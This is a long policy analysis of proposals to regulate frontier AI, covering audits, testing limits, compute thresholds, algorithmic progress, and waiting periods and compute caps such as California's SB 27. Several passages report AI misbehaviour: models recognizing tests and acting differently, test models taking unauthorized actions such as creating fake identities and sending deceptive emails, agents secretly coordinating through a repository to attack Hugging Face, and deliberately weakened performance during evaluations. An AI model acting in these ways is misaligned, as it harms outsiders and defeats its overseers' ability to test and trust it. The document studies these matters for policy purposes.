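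The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. That standard accounts for the benefits lost to delay, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about the benefits of a model that might speed up medical research and also help someone build a weapon. The auditors would also be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Lori Trahan. Immunity might persuade more firms to conduct audits, but it would remove one reason to conduct them carefully.

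Under the draft, a company that broke one of the reporting rules for a whole year would owe at most $365 million, or $1 million a day. That could ruin a developer that had just passed the bill's $500 million revenue threshold for large companies. A much larger company might treat the fine as a cost of doing business, though a court could also order it to comply. Officials could not regulate an activity using information that a developer gave CAISI about it. That protection should make companies more willing to share bad results, but would also make it harder for the government to act on them.

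On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft. It keeps the audits and reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

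### What a test can prove

A tester who gets a model to break into a secure computer has shown that the model has that ability, but the model may still have it if the tester fails, because someone with better prompts, better tools or more time might succeed. Suppose a model breaks into a certain system on 1% of attempts. A tester who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of seeing it work, while a criminal who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed.

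Testers also need to examine two versions of a model. The first has its safeguards reduced or removed, and shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it or bypassing its safeguards. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI such versions, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The second is the version customers will use, which shows how well the safeguards work, although testing can miss weaknesses like the one Amazon researchers later found in Fable 5's safeguards.

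Models may also behave differently during a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could leave dangerous abilities undetected. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily change its behavior, but its good behavior in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them.

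A tester depends on the developer for much of the evidence, because the developer supplies the model, explains its safeguards and often knows best how to bring out its abilities. Khan points out that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with the companies. Whoever chooses the measures largely decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI will also have to hire from the companies it tests, since few people elsewhere have the expertise, so Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon staff can return to the industry.

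The government could do the testing itself instead of licensing private firms. Khan thinks this could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also argues that the federal government should lead, because no state has the same expertise and access. But a government tester can face political pressure. Axios reports that Chris Fall became CAISI's director after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job. A director who can be removed that quickly may hesitate to report bad results for a model the White House wants released.

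Testing itself can cause harm. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards to test their hacking abilities. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. In the Meta incident, an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly and accidentally given the model internet access, according to a report that Nolan summarizes. A law that requires more testing should also set standards for containing the models during tests, including government tests.

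### Models that the public never gets

A test tied to public release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers traced the attack back to early May, when agents in a security evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents gradually turned the repository into a message board where they shared partial exploits and divided up work. A 30-day review before launch might not have begun by then.

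The reported White House framework would require companies to limit their own employees' access to a model while the government reviews it, according to an Axios report cited by Nolan. But officials want to review models that are almost ready to launch, so by then a company might already have used the model for months to write code and run experiments.

The companies' proposals cover more of this period. OpenAI wants certified assessors to examine the largest developers regularly, including their most capable internal models and their progress in using AI to build better AI. Anthropic would require risk reports to cover any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones on sale, and would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models. In the draft bill, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger the report required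 at release. Large developers would still have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and how they manage the catastrophic risks of doing so.

The European Commission is looking into tests that went wrong. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

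Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and a security test of an unreleased model seems to fit the exemption. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organizations. The companies could reply that they never intended to test outside the laboratory. The exemption would also be harder to claim if the company was testing a model it already sold. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could fine a company for what a model does to customers after release but might have no power under the Act to fine it for attacks on outsiders during pre-release testing.

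Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring a test before a developer lets a new model work unsupervised on its internal computers. But the exemption has a good reason behind it, because researchers try many versions of a model and a government review of each one would greatly slow ordinary experiments. Internal use also has no public launch date, so to know when the test was required, regulators would need regular reports, whistleblowers or evaluators inside the company, which Amodei proposed in November.

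### Lessons from aircraft and drugs

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if something goes wrong. He prefers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a template for AI regulation. The FAA must certify a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground the aircraft later.

Engineers know a lot about how wings and engines fail, and they can test them against published standards. AI evaluators have no comparable standard for whether an agent will escape human control. An airliner's design also stays much the same for years, whereas an AI company may change a model's filters or tools every few weeks. OpenAI's proposal would require new evaluations only when changes exceed certain thresholds, which seems necessary to keep CAISI from spending most of its time on minor updates.

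Aircraft certification also shows that an experienced regulator with the power to block a product can still approve a dangerous one when it relies on the company for information. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee investigation concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA about the software involved in both crashes.

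Drug regulation offers better evidence on the harm delay can cause. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and he wants regulators to move faster on drugs developed with AI. He also wants more regulation of AI itself. These positions are compatible if, as he expects, AI makes new drugs safer and easier to assess while AI models become more dangerous.

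A 1992 American law let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster approvals brought benefits equivalent to well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs that turned out to be unsafe caused a loss of no more than about 56,000 years. But the deadlines may have led to hurried decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the analysis. These studies support giving CAISI enough staff to work quickly, but they give less support to OpenAI's rule that a missed deadline should end the review.

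A 30-day test costs far less than an eight-year one, but it can still cost more than it's worth. It pays off only if

chance the model is dangerous × chance the test leads to a fix × harm avoided > value lost during the delay.

Suppose a month's delay costs customers and the company $200 million, the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the test has a 50% chance of finding the danger in time to prevent the harm. The test is worthwhile only if that harm would exceed $20 billion. The harm could be that large for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not for a slightly better office assistant. If better methods raised the chance of finding the danger to 90%, the threshold would fall to about $11 billion. False alarms would raise it, because they delay safe models.

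A compulsory test is therefore easiest to justify for the few models that could cause severe and irreversible harm, and for those models the government agency should be able to block release. If it could only publish a warning, the company that wants to launch would still make the final decision, even after the agency had found a serious danger. To limit abuse, the law could name the dangers that justify a block, let the developer appeal quickly to a court, and allow the agency only one short extension if it misses its deadline.

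## Where should a regulator set the threshold?

A law that made every AI developer submit to outside tests would also cover a student training a small model for a class. Lawmakers avoid this with a threshold, a measured level at which a rule begins to apply. A company below the threshold keeps full control of its schedule, so the choice of measure largely determines which companies' schedules a rule can affect.

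California's frontier AI law, SB 53, directs state officials reviewing its threshold to consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A good threshold should also separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, but no single measure does well on all four criteria.

| Measure | How to measure it | When a regulator can know it | How a company could game it | What it misses |
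|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculate it from the size of the model and its training data | Before training starts | Split up the training, or copy a larger model's abilities | Efficient models, and computing done after training |
| Revenue or spending | Company accounts | After the year ends, or earlier from budgets | Move sales or costs to another company | Rich start-ups without sales, or dangerous models that are cheap to train |
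| Capability | Tests of the model | Late in training or afterwards | Hold back tools or effort during the test | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
| Autonomy | Check which actions need a person's approval | Once the product is designed, though a new setting can change it | Add approvals that users click through | Harm that a person approves |
| Users | Count accounts | After release | Sell through other companies | Internal use, and harm that needs only one user |
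| Machines in service | Permits and registrations | Before each expansion | Divide the fleet among subsidiaries | How much and where each machine operates |

### Calculating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion training tokens therefore needs

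6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

The exact product is 9.96 × 10^24, so this model would fall just below a threshold of 10^25, and another 100 billion tokens would put it over.

The main advantage of this measure is that the developer chooses both numbers before training begins, so a regulator can apply it earlier than a capability test. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

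Checking the compute a developer reports is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to do this, or to find training runs that the developer leaves out. Developers that rent computers leave records with a cloud provider, but the largest developers also have their own data centers.

A developer can also get a lot of ability from little compute through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute (Anson Ho, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, February 2026). Even without distillation, a better model may need less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because the company put more effort into the later stages of training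 a smaller model (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*).

Models that reason at length do much of their computing while answering a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none of them counts that computing.

### The numbers in the law

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, but at different levels and with different additions.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Who can change the number |
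|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission can also designate models below the line | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Strictest duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | The legislature |

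Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that crosses 10^25 is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer can try to prove otherwise. The Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that it judges equally capable or influential.

No such argument arises in California or New York, because both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) along with the original run, as the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. A company that adds a long second round of training to an existing model can't restart the count at zero. New York's original law also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, JD Supra reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright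 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the rule on distilled models. Illinois has since adopted California's two numbers.

The $500 million condition spares small companies, and regulators can easily check it from company accounts. Both states count the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by moving sales elsewhere. But a start-up that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and face only the lighter duties, such as publishing the model's intended uses and reporting serious incidents. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would close most of this gap by covering developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

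A company that crosses any of these thresholds must assess and report risks, but it doesn't have to wait. In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a danger well before a public launch.

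The numbers have little science behind them. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces 10^26 to a Biden administration order of 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. People who want binding international limits disagree even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a level at which training would be banned, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would ban training at a tenth of the compute at which Europe presumes a model to be risky.

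### How better algorithms erode a fixed number

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it drops to a ninth after two years. Suppose a model needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training today to be able to carry out a serious cyberattack alone. Two years later, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold.

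How soon this happens depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Share still needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1/4 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 1/9 | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 1/100 | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 1/2,500 | 7 months |

The threefold figure is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses this estimate for pretraining. But much recent progress has come from later stages of training. Ho's best guess for all training, in his February 2026 article, is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

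*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic AI risk, gives a still higher figure. MIRI looked at models that matched an existing level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. This catch-up rate is especially relevant to a regulator who wants to know how soon smaller developers could reproduce a known dangerous capability.

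The estimates vary so much because companies rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks quickly become too easy to be useful for comparing old models with new ones. Ho also acknowledges that one of his methods assumed all companies had equally good software at any given time. A critic calculated that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

The rate may also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some important innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In its experiments, the transformer, a modern design, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for today's much larger models, small developers benefit less from new algorithms than the average suggests, and a fixed threshold erodes more slowly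 for them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their own algorithmic progress every few months, and urges them to publish the data. Regulators could legally require the largest developers to publish it.

The fall in the price of using AI is a separate figure. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That is what a customer pays to run a finished model, and it can fall because chips get cheaper or companies cut their profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold to more efficient algorithms. A regulator who adjusted a training threshold by the price figure could therefore move it much too far.

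### Should the number go up or down?

Each ability takes less compute to reach over time, but the largest training runs keep growing, by about 5-fold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Under laws that require only reports, this means more paperwork. If a law instead delayed each model by a month, at a cost of $200 million as in the earlier example of a government test, the total would rise from $6 billion for 30 models to $40 billion for 200, and most of those models might be harmless.

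A regulator would have to raise the compute threshold to keep covering only the most advanced models, but lower it to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for lowering it, and warns that compute rules would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

SB 53, by contrast, directs officials to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", although its opening findings state that smaller or less advanced models may also pose catastrophic risks in the future. The most advanced models deserve attention because nobody yet knows everything they can do. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better one comes out. A rule against known dangers therefore needs a threshold based on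 the dangerous ability itself.

### Can a regulator measure an AI researcher?

A regulator could apply a rule once an agent can do an AI researcher's work. A company with such an agent could run thousands of copies to improve its next model, perhaps faster than anyone could check the results. Anthropic's proposed rules cover automated research but still use compute and money as the threshold, though the company says a capability threshold may make sense later.

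A regulator has to define the job before it can write the test. An AI researcher writes code and runs experiments, but also decides which questions are worth asking and notices when a promising result is a mistake. An agent might be excellent at coding but poor at these judgments. OpenAI avoided this problem by writing its own definition of an AI "research intern."

A regulator could give the agent 20 real research projects and ask experts whether its work was as good as a human team's. If the agent succeeded on 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 30% to 70%, so the regulator couldn't tell whether it had reached a pass mark of 60%. With 80 projects and the same success rate, the interval would run from 39% to 61%, which still includes the pass mark, and the experts would have four times as much work to judge. By the time they finished, the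 company might be using a newer model.

The company would also have a reason to make its agent look weak. During testing, it could give the agent fewer tools or less computing time than its own staff give it when they use it. Evaluators would need access to the company's internal setup to notice.

A regulator could also measure what happens inside the company. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, merged code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Such records come from real work, so they avoid the problems of an artificial test. But more code doesn't necessarily mean better research, and the evidence appears only after the agents have begun to speed up the work.

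A regulator has to set the threshold below the dangerous level because agents can keep improving during testing and enforcement. Suppose a 60% success rate would be dangerous, agents improve by 10 percentage points every three months, and testing and enforcement together take six months. The rule should then begin to apply at 40%. If AI speeds up its own development, that 20-point margin could be too small.

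Compute can help a regulator choose which models to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would keep compute as the main trigger, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has anticipated, and would use capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. A low threshold does little harm if it leads only to a notification and a quick test. A duty to delay or withhold a model is much more burdensome, so it should depend mainly on the test results.

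### Autonomy, users and machines

Some harms depend less on how a company trained a model than on how people use it. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's autonomy and its number of users when deciding whether to designate it. The annex presumes that a model has a wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

A threshold based on user numbers suits harms that grow with adoption, such as misinformation or a bad tutoring system in thousands of schools. User numbers are a poor measure of internal deployment, however. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer could use the model under test. Account totals can also undercount users, since one business account may serve millions of people, and a developer that releases a model's weights can't count everyone who runs it.

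A regulator could set the threshold for particular actions, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any agent that can spend more than $1,000 without human approval. That is easier to check than an agent's overall level of autonomy, which can differ between two modes of the same product. But a company could split a large payment into small ones or add an approval button that busy users press without reading, so the regulator would have to count total spending and check whether users ever reject a payment.

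For driverless cars and robots, the number of machines is a natural measure because each additional machine exposes more people to a possible accident. Federal rules already cap how many vehicles a manufacturer can sell under an exemption from safety standards. A fleet limit works less well against software faults, because one bad update can affect every vehicle on the same day. Fleet size is also an incomplete measure of exposure, since a thousand robotaxis in a city center meet far more pedestrians than a thousand trucks on a desert highway.

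### A secret threshold

The US threshold for government review is a classified level of hacking ability, which officials share with AI developers and researchers only "as appropriate", Axios reports. Secrecy could stop a company from adjusting a model, or the version it submits, to score just below the threshold. But companies that have been told the threshold could still do this, and others could estimate it by submitting several models. The scheme is also voluntary, so a company could avoid review by not taking part.

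If the hacking threshold is secret, the public can't judge whether it makes sense. Officials could set it so high that almost no model qualified, or move it to help a favored company, and outsiders might never find out. Any developer can avoid a published compute threshold by planning a training run that stops just short of it, but everyone can see the number and argue about it. The government could keep the exact hacking threshold secret while publishing how many models had crossed it and when officials last changed it, and members of Congress with security clearances could check the rest.

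### Who should be able to change it?

The Commission can amend Europe's threshold through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than two years after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, by then it would take about a twelfth of the compute it took when he signed. New York's new AI office will not begin recommending updates until 2028. The office can write rules to carry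 out the law, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives it no explicit power to change the 10^26 figure.

California lawmakers had considered a faster system for SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Proposed amendments would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

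Companies can plan around a fixed number for years, and an official who wants to help or punish a particular developer can't quietly change it. An agency can respond faster, but companies will lobby it, and a new administration may replace its leaders. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with courts and formal procedures limiting its discretion. Maldonado would have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

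A legislature could combine the two by setting a range, such as 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and letting an agency choose a number within it. The agency would have to publish its evidence and give advance notice of each change, so that a company wouldn't be caught by a new threshold halfway through a training run. For urgent cases, the agency would also need a power like the Commission's to designate a single model below the threshold, subject to a quick court appeal.

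## Can a law slow companies directly, with waiting periods or caps on computing?

A law can limit the speed of AI development without anyone having to decide whether a particular model is safe. A waiting period bars a company from using a new model in its own AI research for a set time. A compute cap limits how much of its computing power the company can use for that research. Officials can enforce these rules mainly with dates and records of computer use, whereas a government safety test depends on measures of danger that experts still dispute. But these rules delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

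Waiting periods and caps on computing both target recursive self-improvement, in which a company uses a new model for AI research, finishes the next model sooner, and then uses that one to speed up the research again. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this loop was the main reason AI had been advancing much faster since the summer.

Companies can use AI to develop AI to many degrees. In his November essay, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei notes that companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. He would use a waiting period to draw a line between the two.

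### How a wait changes the timeline

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model. Every model takes the same amount of work, but each new one makes research 1.5 times as fast once the researchers can use it. During a waiting period, the researchers keep using the newest model whose waiting period has ended. The table shows the day the company finishes each model.

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
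|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 200 | 205 | 230 |
| Third | 253 | 263 | 310 |
| Fourth | 289 | 303 | 367 |
| Fifth | 313 | 331 | 413 |

The 14-day wait delays the fifth model by less than three weeks. Four waits add up to 56 days, but research continues with the older model, so each wait delays the company by less than five days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would delay the company by seven days. The 90-day wait delays the fifth model by more than three months, and the company finishes its third model before it can use its second one for research.

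A wait also keeps the loop from speeding up without limit. Without one, each gap in this example is a third shorter than the last, so in theory the company would finish infinitely many models before day 360. In practice, something else would limit it, such as a shortage of chips. With a 90-day wait, research still gets faster, but nothing the company has built in the past three months can add to its speed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

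Gould and Bostock tested the idea on the AI Futures Project's more detailed model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which is generous. Both estimates rely on the same group's modeling, so their agreement is weak confirmation. All of these delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

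According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait could grow over time. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up. He puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low.

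A law would also have to define when the wait begins, because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a checkpoint's weights, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise when many agents work together, take longer to show up. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. Training could continue during the wait, because pausing it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

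This version would cover a model only if it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Someone would have to measure that difference, so a waiting period would still require some capability testing.

### From an open letter to five principles

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter left open how much to slow development.

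Amodei's September essay went further. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He said some agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The attack on Hugging Face had made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

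White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, though DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought parts of the plan needed another look. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent evaluators but wanted companies to speed up the spread of AI's benefits, and said a handful of organizations shouldn't control it.

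In November, Amodei outlined a law built on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can lengthen the wait substantially.
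5. The government has a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

Amodei favors blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models, but he would rather cap compute because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak for officials to avoid disputed judgments about which models to block. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

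### What California's SB 27 would do

On December 7, a week after Amodei's essay, California lawmakers introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill, written by State Senator Josh Becker, is the first to contain both waiting periods and caps on computing. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors it along with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

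The AI Futures Project published *Analyzing SB 27*, a detailed analysis by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They strongly support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, so they aren't neutral, but they also list many faults in it.

| Part of the bill | What it would do | What lawmakers have left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Apply to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | Nothing |
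| Compute cap | From April 1, 2027, limit the share of computing that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents | The share |
| Waiting period | From April 1, 2027, and for a set time after a model's weights last changed, let the developer only train it, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security | The length |
| Reports | Make developers publish their models' capabilities, how they divide their computing, and staff surveys that cover how much AI speeds up their work | Nothing |
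| State powers | From July 2027, let the Office of Emergency Services limit progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing for safety | The limits, which the office would choose |
| Penalties | Allow court orders, and fines for each violation and day of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater | The percentage |

Newsweek describes the cap and the waiting period as limits the emergency office would have the authority to set. According to Lifland and colleagues, the bill itself would impose both from April 1. In that case, the limits would apply even if the office did nothing.

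The waiting period restarts each time the developer changes the model's weights, so retraining a model halfway through would delay the company's own use of the new version. Customers could use the model from the first day, so they might have it for months before its developer could use it for research.

A compute cap works by moving chips to other jobs. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, gives an example of how a company might divide its computing before and after a cap.

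| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguards that screen requests | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. But a cap on the share of chips allows more research as a company grows. A company with 100,000 chips that now uses 64,000 for this research could use only 15,000 under a 15% cap. If it doubled its chips every year, it could use 64,000 again in just over two years. A regulator who wanted the slowdown to last would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the number of chips.

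Lifland and colleagues want both limits because they work at different times. The cap slows research immediately, since human researchers need computing for their experiments too. The waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research, because each new model then speeds up research more. They think the bill could provide "quite optimistically, a year or so" of extra time.

To meet the April deadline and avoid the usual wait until the following January, lawmakers would have to pass SB 27 as an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even April might be too late. One of the analysis's authors gives May 2027 as the median date for an AI that can match the best human AI researchers, and the others give dates later that year. Congress could also overrule the state. Newsweek reports that the draft Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI model development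 for three years.

### Ways around the limits

Both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could avoid them by doing its research with a new, smaller model. Lifland and colleagues think such a model could probably already outperform the older, larger models that the company could use after a wait of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

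The size of this loophole depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the wait was six months, and the best model a company could use had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. A new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match it only if the compute needed had fallen tenfold in six months, a rate of 100-fold a year. That is faster than MIRI's estimate of 60-fold a year and well above Ho's best guess of tenfold, so the loophole may be narrower than feared. But a small model can make up some of the difference by computing for longer on each problem, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute.

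A developer could also let others do the research. A start-up could use the newest model for AI research on the day it went on sale, and the computing wouldn't count toward the developer's cap. The developer could then buy the start-up or license its results. To close this gap, a law would have to restrict what customers do with a model, which would be much harder to police than a company's own research.

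The $1 billion test has a similar weakness. It counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could fall below the threshold by moving some of its spending to smaller models. A developer that uses several kinds of chip could also choose a method of measuring its computing that makes its research share look small, and assign its chips accordingly.

Lawmakers have not yet filled in the percentage of revenue for fines, so the only figure is $1 million a day. That is little to a company that expects to gain billions from being ahead of its competitors. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and there would be no criminal penalties.

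### Can anyone check?

SB 27 doesn't require independent verification of the reports until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit them. That is a serious gap, because a company that reports using 15% of its computing for research may be using much more.

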